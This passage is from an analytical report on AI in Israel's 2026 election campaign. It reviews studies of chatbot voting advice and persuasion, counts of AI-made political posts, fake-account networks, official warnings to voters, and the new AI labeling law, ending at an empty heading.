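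In a further experiment with 1,711 people, some versions of GPT-4o had instructions to be persuasive or to agree with whatever the user already thought. Neither kind changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary version did. The experiment differed from the Science study in two ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Its British participants were trying to establish facts and judged whether statements were true, while participants in the Science study discussed an opinion with a chatbot that supported or opposed it. The British experiment also compared persuasive chatbots with an ordinary one, which was itself informing people.

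The UK AI Security Institute writes in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but notes that the study covered one country and a few models in short sessions. The study's four topics had been in the news for years, so the models had plenty of reliable text about them to learn from, which was not true of Israel's new parties.

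American experiments agree that chatbots can inform people, though not always better than the alternatives:

- Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT with Google and with no help, on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.
- Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, gave Californians either an ordinary digital voter guide or a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's 2024 referendums. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. It had no clear effect on whether they said they voted or on which way.
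- *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a test with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used the chatbot reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party.
- Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had AI write warnings about false election rumors and showed them to American voters as articles or in a chatbot conversation. They reduced belief in the rumors.

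The two voter-guide chatbots and the rumor warnings used material that the researchers had chosen. These experiments show what a carefully built chatbot can do for voters, but they are weaker evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that picks its own sources.

### When the chatbot gives voting advice

The experiment closest to what the Israeli survey asked about comes from Canada. Sevi, a researcher at the University of Toronto, tested a voting advice chatbot on voters, according to the university's arts and science news site (Macdonald, 2026). The chatbot improved their knowledge of where the parties stood, even on issues they hadn't named as a main concern, where the gain was about four percentage points. But Sevi found little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

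Together with the BallotBot result, this suggests that people can learn a lot from a chatbot and still vote as they had planned. Most voters presumably knew roughly which party suited them, and the new information confirmed it. Both chatbots differ from an ordinary one that puts a single party at the top of a list, as Gemini did with Beyachad.

Advice of that sort could improve some people's choices. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took the answers of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each of them should support. This was a simulation, and none of these voters saw the advice. The researchers scored how well each party matched a voter with the formula

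$$\text{Match with party } j = -\sum_{i} w_i \times |x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$ from 1 to 11, $z_{ij}$ is party $j$'s position, and $w_i$ is how much the issue matters to the voter, from 1 to 5. A perfect match scores zero. If a voter puts themselves at 9 on immigration, a party stands at 7, and the voter gives the issue the highest importance, the difference of two is multiplied by five and takes ten points off the match.

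For a slim majority of the voters, the party Gemini chose matched their views better than the one they had voted for. It was a worse match for just over 10%. The gains were largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who tend not to use traditional voting advice applications.

The test somewhat favored Gemini. The formula covered only taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and Gemini received voters' views on only these issues. Real voters had other reasons for their choices, such as the candidates for chancellor, and votes cast for those reasons count as poor matches under the formula. Still, Gemini's answers matched a standard calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties in just under 70% of cases, a fair result for a program not designed for this purpose.

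The remaining disagreements favored some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard calculation did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The pattern was even clearer in the Japanese test by Miyazaki and Hall. All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, according to Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research center. Advice that is good for the average user can therefore still give one party extra votes.

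### An illustration in votes and seats

A simple calculation shows how much that could matter in Israel. The numbers in it are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that 3% of voters asked a chatbot for a recommendation, which is about the share of American adults who wanted suggestions on how to choose. Suppose also that one in ten of them switched to the same list because of the answer. The share of votes that moved would be

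$$0.03 \times 0.10 = 0.003$$

or 0.3%. With 120 seats in the Knesset, that is worth 0.36 of a seat, or about a third of one.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Voters who ask for a recommendation | Share of them who switch to the same list | Votes moved | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 20 | 0.15% | 0.2 |
| 3% | 1 in 10 | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| 8% | 1 in 10 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1 in 10 | 2.5% | 3.0 |

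The last row assumes that everyone in the survey's 25% went on to ask a chatbot for a recommendation, which is very unlikely. The 8% is the earlier rough guess at actual use.

The figure of one in ten may be too high, because the Canadian chatbots were meant to persuade people and raised their candidates' shares by only five to seven points. However, voters who ask for advice may be more willing to take it than people in a paid experiment. Nobody has measured this for ordinary chatbots.

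The assumption that everyone switches to the same list probably matters more. Kahan's four chatbots ranked three different lists first for the same voter, and switches in different directions partly cancel out. The effect would be large only if the most popular chatbots leaned the same way, and even then, switches between lists in the same bloc would not change that bloc's strength.

A shift of 0.3 percentage points could still matter for a list near the 3.25% threshold, since moving from 3.1% to 3.4% could take it from no seats to four. Those seats would come from all the other lists roughly in proportion to their size, including lists in its own bloc, so the bloc might gain about two seats overall. That gain can decide who forms a government when the blocs are close.

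Parties have missed the threshold this narrowly before. The left-wing party Meretz won 3.16% in Israel's 2022 election and lost all its seats. In Germany in 2025, the BSW, one of the two parties that Gemini hardly ever recommended, won 4.98% and missed the 5% threshold.

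## What monitoring found of false information and AI content in the campaign

Politicians posted AI-made images and videos every day during the campaign, so Israelis could come across AI without opening a chatbot. In the association's survey, 71% of respondents said they had encountered false information about the election frequently or occasionally. 56.8% said the same of fake or impersonating accounts, and 48.2% of AI used to harm or defame someone. These figures are self-reported, so it helps to compare them with counts of actual posts and accounts.

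Nobody appears to have counted false claims across the whole campaign, so there is no figure to compare directly with the 71%. But researchers counted politicians' use of AI, and watchdogs, journalists, the police and the Shin Bet (Israel's domestic security service) exposed networks of fake accounts.

### How much AI politicians used

The most systematic count comes from "This is AI", an Open University project led by Anat Ben-David. According to Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting*, it collects what politicians and parties publish on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and looks for signs of AI in this order:

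1. a notice from the account's operator that the item was made with AI
2. a label from the platform
3. a watermark from the AI tool
4. if there are none of these, a positive result from AI-detection software, which people then review

The first three are strong evidence. Detection software raises false alarms and also misses items. Human reviewers probably catch the false alarms more often than the missed items, so the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

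Between 28 July and mid-August, politicians and parties published 8,611 posts, of which 1,097 (12.7%) used AI at least in part. About three-quarters of the AI items were videos and the rest were images.

| Party | Posts using AI, 28 July to mid-August | Share of all AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Likud | 773 | 70% |
| The Democrats | 56 | 5% |
| Yisrael Beytenu | 55 | 5% |
| Yashar | 38 | 3% |
| Beyachad, with Yesh Atid | 30 | 3% |
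| Otzma Yehudit | 30 | 3% |
| All others | 115 | 10% |

Likud politicians probably didn't lead in AI content only because they posted more. They would have had to publish 70% of all posts for their rate of AI use to match everyone else's.

Four Likud politicians published 385 AI posts, half of the party's total and more than a third of the total for all parties: Ariel Kallner (179), Hanoch Milwidsky (79), Dudi Amsalem (66) and Avihai Boaron (61). Calcalist attributes Likud's volume partly to its approaching primaries, in which candidates were promoting themselves on tight budgets. Many of these posts may therefore have been aimed at Likud members choosing the party's candidates, not at voters choosing between parties.

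AI use rose quickly at first, from nine posts on 28 July (3.4% of that day's total) to 138 on a Friday in August (19.8%). But the overall share was lower in the latest count, which Kennedy reported on election day, with AI used in almost 15% of more than 50,000 posts. Likud still had the highest proportion, at just under a third of its posts. The share of Netanyahu's own posts that used AI had grown from 16% in mid-August to more than a quarter.

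Other parties' use of AI went up and down. Yuval Einhorn's *No budget for the election campaign?* (2026), in the business daily Globes, named Yashar and Likud as the heaviest users in the last week of August. A week later, Einhorn reported that Yashar had cut back. By late September, many small parties were taking up AI, according to Einhorn's *The answer to the electoral threshold*. AI makes sense for a list that is struggling to reach the 3.25% threshold and can't afford a film crew.

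### AI-made is not the same as false

The project does not judge whether posts are true. Netanyahu's AI items up to mid-August included a retouched photo advertising a podcast interview and a picture marking six years of the Abraham Accords, Israel's 2020 agreements with Arab states. Another item was a video with excerpts from an authentic Channel 14 interview with a Gazan, in which AI produced only some of the threatening graphics around the interview. Ben-David told Calcalist that most of the content similarly mixes authentic and AI-generated material.

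Other AI posts show events that never happened but would fool hardly anyone. *Liberman and Eisenkot riding a horse?* (Meital Weisberg, 2026) introduced the project to Globes readers with a picture of the two opposition leaders on a Trojan horse. Kennedy describes a video in which Eisenkot holds a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, who leads the Arab party Ra'am. Its message was that a vote for Eisenkot would bring Arab politicians to power. Voters can dispute that message, but it would be just as true or false in a newspaper cartoon. The project does not, however, count false claims made in plain text.

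Kennedy wrote that almost 15% of the posts contained "AI-generated deepfakes", which can't be right. Fifteen percent of 50,000 posts over 13 weeks is about 80 a day. The project also counts deepfakes separately, and Einhorn's *Ahead of the election*, published on 19 October, reported a sharp rise to a then-record 35 a day for three consecutive days. Most of the 80 must therefore have been something else.

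The 15% is therefore a poor comparison for the survey's 48.2%. An AI-made jingle for a Likud primary candidate adds to the project's count, but it isn't a use of AI to harm or defame a person. The deepfake count is a closer comparison, although deepfakes can also be friendly. One of Netanyahu's videos shows AI versions of him and Donald Trump sitting and laughing together.

Politicians also attacked each other without AI. *The Goal Is to Smear* (Saar Hess, 2026) reported that ynet checked party leaders' posts and found that more than half of what Eisenkot, Liberman and Golan wrote on X was negative. Netanyahu was the target of 278 posts, 3.6 times as many as anyone else, while his own posts were most often classified as AI.

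### Disputed videos

Two AI videos about Eisenkot caused open disputes, and they raise different problems.

In June, Yashar petitioned the Central Elections Committee to remove a video by Bezalel Smotrich's Religious Zionist Party. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel* reports that the partly AI-generated video showed Eisenkot in political alliances that never occurred. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents and uses AI to write the summaries. This summary gives only Yashar's side. It also classifies the case as "realized harm", saying that the video misled voters, but cites no evidence that any voter believed it.

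In the July video from Netanyahu and Likud, Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man who stands for Israeli unity, then swerves at the last moment and embraces Abbas. Many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who died fighting in Gaza. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son* reports the reactions. Limor Livnat, a former Likud minister, called the video pathetic, and Avi Benayahu, a former army spokesman, told Netanyahu that the video humiliated Netanyahu himself more than anyone else.

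After the backlash, Netanyahu and Likud released a second version with a woman in place of the young man. With it, Netanyahu wrote that extremists were spreading "false conspiracy theories" to hide the simple truth that Eisenkot could not form a government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan. The original video never identified the figure as Gal Eisenkot, and the coverage does not establish whether the resemblance was intended.

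The outrage was more about cruelty than deception. Viewers were unlikely to think that Eisenkot had really run past a young man to hug Abbas. The political claim was a forecast about coalitions, and the results partly supported it. The opposition bloc fell short of a majority and would have needed either the Arab-led lists or partners from Netanyahu's bloc. But Netanyahu's bloc also lacked a majority.

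By the end of August, two more videos suspected of using AI had been taken down after complaints to the Central Elections Committee, according to Einhorn. A month later, Einhorn reported that Golan and Yair Lapid, the leader of Yesh Atid, had been forced to delete posts, so the problem was not confined to the right. *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, found inflammatory clips and slogans on both sides and reported that candidates with ties to bereaved or hostage families were facing vile abuse.

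### Foreign networks

FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog that tracks fictitious accounts, is the source of much of what the public knows about foreign interference. It told AFP that Iranian networks ran most of the campaigns it had identified and that others came from Russia (Ifrah, 2026, *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*). The networks address all kinds of voters, including West Bank settlers and Arab citizens. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026), which describes a report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute, also names Qatar as a country involved.

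For example, a user called "Daniel Omer" posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife surrounded by menacing soldiers, with a caption promising them the same end as the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu and his wife, who were shot by a firing squad in 1989. The post looked as if it came from the left, and Netanyahu's angry supporters circulated it widely as proof of incitement against him. According to FakeReporter, the account appeared to belong to an Iranian operation.

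Other accounts wait before doing anything hostile. Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media 'sleeper cells' trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*, from late 2025, describes a Facebook fan group with thousands of Israeli members for Naama Lazimi, a Knesset member from the Democrats. Lazimi grew suspicious and contacted FakeReporter, which found that an Iranian operator posing as an Israeli had set up the group. She asked Meta, Facebook's owner, several times to remove it and also alerted the National Cyber Directorate, but the group was still active when the article appeared.

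Nearly one in five of the disinformation campaigns that FakeReporter identified got something into the Israeli media as genuine news. The share may be lower among foreign campaigns in general, because a campaign that reaches the news is easier to notice than one that nobody reads. Even so, people who avoid social networks could have seen some of this material. Chatbots could also have drawn on it, since they relied mostly on news sites in Chatoptic's test. David Siman Tov, of the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, warned in Ifrah's report that hostile actors could pollute the information that trains and feeds AI models. Nobody has shown that this affected a chatbot's answers about the Israeli election.

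More reports followed in October:

- The public broadcaster Kan found that foreign-linked bots active around the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 had returned to influence political discussion, according to Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026).
- The Shin Bet acted against accounts that it linked to a foreign campaign, as Israel National News reported five days before the vote. Rad (2026), in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*, adds that researchers thought the riskiest period might come after the polls closed.
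- A report described by Dana Guterzon (2026), in *Millions were exposed to her inciting content*, mapped efforts by Iran, by Russia's Doppelganger operation and by Isnad, a network of fake accounts with ties to the Muslim Brotherhood.
- Alethea, a company that tracks influence operations, found that Doppelganger had used more than 1,000 fake accounts and posed as leading Israeli and French media. NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026) puts its output at about 150,000 posts in three days.

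Alethea's figures work out at up to 50 posts per account per day, which helps explain how so few accounts could be noticed by so many people. But the figures combine operations against Israel, France and the United States, and the total of 150,000 counts posts whether or not anyone read them.

### Fake accounts run from Israel

Some of the networks were domestic. In September, the watchdog FakeReporter described more than 100 accounts with AI-generated profile pictures that posed as ordinary Israelis and promoted Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of Itamar Ben-Gvir. *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that FakeReporter linked the accounts to the office of Ofer Rosenbaum, the party's campaign manager, based on their connections to several genuine campaign accounts.

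The accounts replied to posts in large numbers, rewording one or two messages so that the replies looked like a consensus. Their targets included politicians from Ben-Gvir's own side. When Smotrich promoted Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, they replied that voters weren't "buying this bluff". They also attacked Channel 14 after it criticized Ben-Gvir.

FakeReporter had firmer evidence for the fake pictures than for its suspicion that AI was also writing the replies. It suspected this because the replies were so uniform, but people working from a script could produce the same pattern. X has removed accounts after similar FakeReporter findings in the past, which counts in FakeReporter's favor.

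A New York Times investigation found a larger operation, according to Daniel Edelson (2026) in *"Especially disturbing and dangerous"*. The newspaper reported that a Tel Aviv company had used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step) to take control of a thousand accounts, which joined discussion of the election. The investigation also covered fully autonomous campaigns by Iran and China.

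Just before the vote, NEWSru.co.il reported that police had uncovered a network of suspicious accounts on X. On the eve of the election, Turgeman (2026) wrote in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* that police had taken down two domestic networks but could identify only a fraction of the people behind such manipulation.

These findings make it plausible that 56.8% of Israeli internet users had come across fake accounts, but they can't confirm the number. No one has published how many Israelis saw posts from these networks, and some respondents were probably thinking of ordinary fraud. The association documented an Instagram page that used Channel 14's profile image and a deepfake interview with Amir Yaron, the governor of the Bank of Israel, to sell a fake financial product. Someone who saw that page could accurately report both a fake account and a harmful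 use of AI without having seen anything about the election.

### How prepared the state was

The State Comptroller, who audits the government, had already criticized its defenses against foreign influence online. According to the abstract of *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (State Comptroller of Israel, 2026), as of March 2026 Israel had no comprehensive national policy on the problem and no authority responsible for leading the government's efforts. Most preparation for elections began only shortly before them, when the risk was greatest. The comptroller also found gaps in monitoring and public education.

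Ifrah quotes the comptroller as calling Israel "completely unprepared", which describes the situation some months before the election. In October, the Shin Bet acted in consultation with the Central Elections Committee and the State Attorney's Cyber Department, which shows that agencies could still work together without a national policy. But it acted only days before the vote, and the comptroller had criticized such late action. An audit like this also can't establish how much damage the weak defenses allowed.

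### What the public feared

The Israel Democracy Institute's July index found that 70% of Israelis saw a risk of attempts to undermine the electoral process, according to Israel National News. The figure was 72% among Jews and 58.5% among Arabs.

This is evidence of worry rather than harm, and the worry does not seem to come mainly from encountering false information. On the left, 90.5% saw a risk, compared with 76% in the center and 66% on the right, yet in the association's survey the left reported encountering slightly less false information than the right. The phrase "attempts to undermine the electoral process" is also broad enough to cover Iranian bots, a government that delays the vote, or a losing side that rejects the result. People on the left may have had Netanyahu's government in mind.

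### Similar exposure, uneven production

The survey's even spread of exposure and Likud's 70% share of early AI posts can both be true, because the survey measured exposure to content and the 70% is a share of posts.

The published breakdown by camp covers false information of any kind, and the press reports give no such breakdown for AI used to harm or defame. Many of Likud's AI posts were self-promotion by primary candidates, which few people on either side would call false.

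Posts also travel between camps. Many of the people who shared and discussed the Eisenkot video were Netanyahu's critics, while his supporters spread the "Daniel Omer" picture. Respondents may also be quicker to call a claim false when it comes from the other side, which would produce similar totals in each camp even if the camps had seen different posts. So the survey doesn't show that the two sides produced similar amounts of false information, nor does Likud's lead in AI content show that the party produced more of it.

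### What monitoring misses

"This is AI" covers politicians and parties on four open platforms. It leaves out posts by ordinary supporters, who also made AI content, and all private messages, including those in the Telegram and WhatsApp groups that some first-time voters rely on for political information. An opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute described a hypothetical election day on which voters receive WhatsApp voice notes, apparently from someone they know, warning them to stay home because of violence at polling stations. Monitors of public posts could not see such messages.

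Israeli campaigns have used private channels before. *Dark Cycles*, a peer-reviewed study, examines a Facebook Messenger chatbot that Netanyahu's campaign ran in both 2019 elections. The chatbot contacted users and collected data about them, then tried to shape their views through repeated messages and choices designed to steer them. The study argues that such tools escape public and regulatory oversight because the propaganda passes from one person to another.

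A voter's conversation with ChatGPT is equally private, so even a full count of the campaign's AI-made videos would not show what chatbots told the people in the survey's 25%.

### Effects on the vote

No review published since the election appears to have measured whether AI content or fake accounts changed votes. Einhorn (2026) reviewed the campaign with the Open University project in *The first AI election is over* and found that the parties that posted the most AI content did not always get the most attention.

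Ifigenia Moutzi, a disinformation researcher, analyzed posts from early October for Kennedy and found that AI content got nearly three times as many likes as other content. One popular video, styled after the game Grand Theft Auto, showed Eisenkot robbing politicians on the right of their votes. The difference in likes may come partly from who was posting, since Netanyahu used AI more than most and has a large following. Likes are also weak evidence that the content changed votes, because people who liked a video mocking Eisenkot were probably not about to vote for him.

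Likud's heavy use of AI does not necessarily explain its first place. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues describe Fidesz's extensive use of AI-generated content as a turning point in campaign strategy, yet Fidesz lost to Tisza by a wide margin. Two elections can't show whether AI content helps or hurts a party, but the amount a party uses is a poor guide to how it will do.

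Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications professor at Reichman University, told Kennedy that AI's influence is so opaque that nobody can be sure anymore whether an election was sound. However, a general review of the evidence, summarized in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, concludes that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes.

Haleva-Amir is right that counting posts won't establish whether AI-made content changed people's votes. Asking them afterwards, as Bezeq did, won't establish it either. Researchers could learn a good deal by interviewing the same voters several times during a campaign and recording what appeared in their feeds. Nobody seems to have done this in Israel in 2026.

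## What voters were advised and what companies were asked to do

The Israel Internet Association recommended chatbots for research but told voters not to ask them whom to vote for. In October, the acting director-general of the Central Elections Committee, which runs Israel's elections, gave stricter advice, telling voters not to consult AI about their vote. The committee also wanted technology companies to stop giving voting recommendations. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court went further and prohibited chatbots from recommending candidates.

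### The association's guide

The association released its guide to false information together with the survey. According to The Jerusalem Post, the association told voters that chatbots can help people learn, compare positions and understand public disputes, but warned that an AI system's answer is not an objective recommendation or an authoritative source. It suggested four prompts to use instead of "Who should I vote for?", though the answers to these can also be wrong.

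| What the voter asks for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| A comparison of the parties' positions on an issue, with a current source for every claim and facts kept apart from interpretation | The chatbot decides which of the 38 lists to include |
| The parties' positions on an issue and the official sources for them | A new list may have published nothing on the issue, and the chatbot may guess |
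| The main arguments for and against a policy, without a recommendation | One side may get the better arguments |
| Questions that would help to compare the candidates fairly on an issue | The choice of questions may suit some candidates more than others |

The last prompt is the safest, because the answer contains few facts to get wrong. The first two are the most useful to someone choosing between lists, but also the riskiest. In the Dutch test, four parties almost never came up, even for voters who agreed with them completely. A comparison that omits a list can do that list the same harm, even if it doesn't recommend anyone. Voters can prevent this by naming the lists they want to compare, which the suggested prompts don't do.

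The prompts also don't address the information a chatbot already has about the user. Shachar found that chatbots named a party much more readily in accounts with a long history. A long history might also affect which policies a comparison emphasizes, though nobody appears to have tested this. Asking from a new account would remove the risk.

The association told voters to open the sources behind an answer and check that they exist, are current and support the claims. Checking that the sources exist would have exposed the invented indexes that Shachar's chatbots cited. Checking that they support the claims is slower but just as necessary, because a chatbot can link to a real page that says something different. For news and posts in general, the guide recommended finding out who was behind a report, preferring authoritative sources, comparing several of them, and checking the date and context.

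This is sound advice, but following it takes work. A voter who compares six lists on five issues gets 30 claims. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, which was roughly ChatGPT's error rate in the October test of American voting logistics, about three of them will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. Opening 30 links might take half an hour, much longer than an election quiz. Since most Israelis don't check AI answers against other sources, many voters would probably use the prompts and skip this step.

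### The Central Elections Committee's warning

Dean Livne, the committee's acting director-general, gave his warning on 12 October at a conference held by ynet and the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. *Acting director-general of the elections committee warns* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that Livne first spoke about bots on social networks, which were spreading the message that the election was rigged before anyone had voted.

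Livne then told people not to consult AI about their vote, because someone who asks again from a different profile will get a different answer, and some answers are biased. Livne added that chatbots search the internet without distinguishing true information from false.

The first reason holds only for voters with the same opinions, since people who want opposite things should be recommended different parties. Livne could also have mentioned that even one voter can get different answers by repeating a question.

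The second reason also applies to search engines, which can't tell truth from falsehood either. In the British experiment, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. But a search engine shows several pages for the user to choose from, while a chatbot combines them into one answer, which makes a bad source harder to notice.

Walla's *Concern at the Elections Committee* (2026) reports that a senior committee official, presumably Livne, warned about political bias in chatbots and the use of personal information to influence voters. The official called on technology companies not to give voting recommendations.

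There is more reason to worry that personal information will affect which party a chatbot recommends than that it will make the chatbot's argument more persuasive. In the large British study, such information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, made a broader case for caution in a blog post for The Times of Israel. She argued that a race was already under way to "poison, bias, or exploit" chatbots and turn them into tools of persuasion, although nobody yet fully understood how persuasive they are in politics. Voters who waited for proof of tampering might get it only after the election. But no one has shown that chatbots in Israel were tampered with, and the same risk would be a reason to distrust news sites and search results.

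It is unclear how much Livne meant to discourage. Taken literally, a warning not to consult AI about voting also rules out using the association's prompts. If he meant only requests for advice, he and the association largely agreed. The committee also has reason to be stricter than a non-profit, because it must stay neutral between the lists and could hardly be seen to endorse a tool that might favor one.

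### What the technology companies did

On the day of Livne's warning, the association appealed to Google, Meta, TikTok, OpenAI and other companies. Anna Barsky (2026) reports in the Maariv article *The elections are approaching and the fakes are on the way* that the association demanded they activate mechanisms against fake news, deception of voters and foreign interference, as they had in other countries.

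With 15 days left before the vote, the companies had little time to build anything new, so the appeal made more sense as a request to switch on tools they already used elsewhere. It also covered different subjects from the committee's request, so a company could have met all three of the association's demands and still let its chatbot rank parties.

TikTok's published rules for the election banned paid political advertising and required labels on realistic content that users had made or altered with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. TikTok also said it would remove fabrications that could mislead voters, impersonate politicians or disrupt the democratic process. The rules did not ban AI, although some headlines said they did.

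On the morning of the election, Globes reported that TikTok, Meta and Google were tightening enforcement and cooperating with the Central Elections Committee (Nevo Trabelsi, 2026, *Account removals and dedicated teams*). The concerns were deepfakes, impersonating accounts and foreign interference. The measures match the association's demands fairly closely, but the companies may have planned them before the association's appeal.

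Rules about posts and accounts don't affect ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers in private conversations. The main chatbots already refused most direct requests for a recommendation in those conversations. But in the test Kahan published on 25 October, nearly two weeks after Livne's warning, all four still ranked parties for an invented voter.

The committee's request had no legal force, so each company could decide whether to comply. A binding prohibition like Brazil's requires every company to comply. It also prevents a company that refuses to give recommendations from losing users to one that gives them.

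### Israel's labeling requirement

The law Israel passed on AI in the campaign applies to campaign material. Israel National News' *Knesset approves Elections Law for the 26th Knesset* (2026) reports that the Knesset gave the law its final approval on 16 July. Campaign material created or substantially edited digitally must carry a clear notice that it was not captured in reality. This part of the law expires a year after election day.

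The Central Elections Committee initiated the law. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* (2026) says that the institute used its own research to secure the labeling requirement and prompted the committee to set up a team to monitor digital campaigning.

When a Knesset committee discussed the requirement in June, Livne said he worried, for example, that anyone with a phone could make a picture of him voting for a particular party. Yoni Gabay (2026) reported the remark for the ultra-Orthodox news site Kikar HaShabbat.

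Justice Noam Sohlberg, the committee's chairman and deputy president of the Supreme Court, issued detailed rules on 26 July. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*, campaign material created or edited with AI needs a label only if it shows a person, place, event, document or object in a way that could pass for authentic documentation. A video of Eisenkot in the style of a computer game would therefore probably not need one. Israel National News' *Central Elections Committee* (2026) described the rules too broadly, as covering all campaign material created or edited with AI.

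According to *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), the publisher can make the disclosure with a written notice or one of two standard symbols. One symbol is for content made entirely or mostly by digital means, and the other is for content materially altered by those means. A written notice must be in the same language as the content.

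The notice's lettering on a video must be at least 5% of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater. On a vertical phone video 1,920 pixels tall, that means letters at least 96 pixels high. Ravia and Hammer write that the notice must stay on screen for the whole video, while The Yeshiva World says it must stay for as long as the altered content appears. In a sound recording, the notice must be read aloud at the beginning and the end. A publisher who follows the rules is presumed to have met the legal duty.

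The rules did not cover one of the campaign's most disputed videos, the AI video of Eisenkot embracing Mansour Abbas. Netanyahu posted it on 20 July, and the rules exempted material first published before 26 July, according to Roman Perl (2026) of the Russian-language site IsraelInfo.

### The case for labels and its limits

The Israel Democracy Institute supported the labeling requirement in an opinion it sent to the Knesset's Constitution Committee on 21 June, while the bill was still under discussion. It cited a 2025 study in which people often did barely better than guessing at identifying AI-made images, with 52% to 54% correct. In another study, people who knew they would hear fake recordings and had received examples recognized only about 73% of the fakes.

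The opinion also argued that Israelis were especially vulnerable. It cited OECD figures showing that 38% of Israeli adults had a literacy level of 1 or below, compared with an OECD average of 27%. Citing the Israel Internet Association, it added that more than 80% of Israelis used chatbots at least once a day. That figure is probably a mistake, since the only share above 80% in the association's studies was for using ChatGPT at all, and daily use was far lower.

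The institute cited research by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. It argued that voters still have a right to know how a party made its material, just as they have a right to know who paid for an advertisement. It answered the objection that users can crop out a label before reposting a video by pointing out that the law already requires advertisers to identify themselves, even though anyone can photograph an advertisement and leave out the name.

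As fakes become common, politicians find it easier to dismiss real footage as AI-made. The institute argued that disclosure would also protect against this. But that works only if campaigns label their AI content reliably, because otherwise a missing label doesn't prove that footage is real.

The institute thought the bill's wording was too broad. "Digital means" could include ordinary word processing. The bill also did not define "publisher", so it might have covered someone who innocently shared a video but missed the party that ordered the video. The institute proposed referring specifically to AI systems and limiting the labelling duty to candidates, political bodies and paid content. The Knesset kept "digital means", so conventional photo editing can also require a label.

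### How older election law applied to AI

Sohlberg was able to act against AI content without the new law. In February, according to Perl, he ordered Likud to remove an AI-made image of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid celebrating the revival of the Joint List with Arab party leaders, and to pay Bennett's party 8,500 shekels.

A later case went against Yashar. On 10 July, Eisenkot posted a video in which he walked past scenes of Israeli life, most of them AI-made. The scenes included soldiers in combat, at a ceremony and at the door of a bereaved family. Likud petitioned against the video under a section of the 1959 election propaganda law that bars campaigns from using public bodies' property, including intangible property such as symbols.

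Eisenkot and his party replied that AI is equally available to every candidate, so they had gained no unfair access to public resources. Sohlberg (2026), in *Election Case 87/26*, disagreed. He held that the army's uniform is an intangible public asset, and saw no real difference between generating soldiers in uniform and filming actors who wear it. He added that the law was meant to keep public property for the public and protect the army's non-political image, as well as to ensure equality between candidates. On 6 August he ordered Eisenkot and Yashar to take the video down and pay Likud 5,000 shekels in costs.

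A label would not have made the video legal, because the objection was to the uniforms, not to deception. Sohlberg also considered whether rulings like this restrict political debate too much, and answered that candidates had plenty of other ways to make the same points.

### Whether the law reaches a private answer

The labeling requirement almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot's written answer to a voter. The rules cover lifelike pictures, video and sound, so a made-up quotation from a party leader in a text answer needs no label. They also apply to published campaign material. A reply to one person in a private conversation is hardly a publication, and the company that runs the chatbot isn't normally campaigning. If a user publishes an AI-made picture as a campaign post, the user must label it.

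Before the bill passed, the Israel Democracy Institute stated in an opinion that the bill did not try to deal with biased chatbots, contaminated information or the use of sensitive personal data for tailored persuasion, and that these required a separate discussion. Eitan Ginzburg's private member's bill on AI in campaigning took a similar approach to the new law, referring to election notices that someone publishes.

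Extending the label to private answers would achieve little, because people who open ChatGPT already know that an AI is answering them. It would be more useful to tell them how old the information is, which party lists the chatbot considered and whether it used their earlier conversations.

Payment could change the legal position. The election law also bans anonymous election notices, which include campaign content published for money. If a party paid a company to mention it favorably in chatbot answers, the committee could argue that each answer was an unlabeled advertisement, but it would still have to show that an answer to one user counts as publication. The same question applies to a chatbot that a party runs itself, like Netanyahu's in 2019.

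### Should chatbots recommend parties at all?

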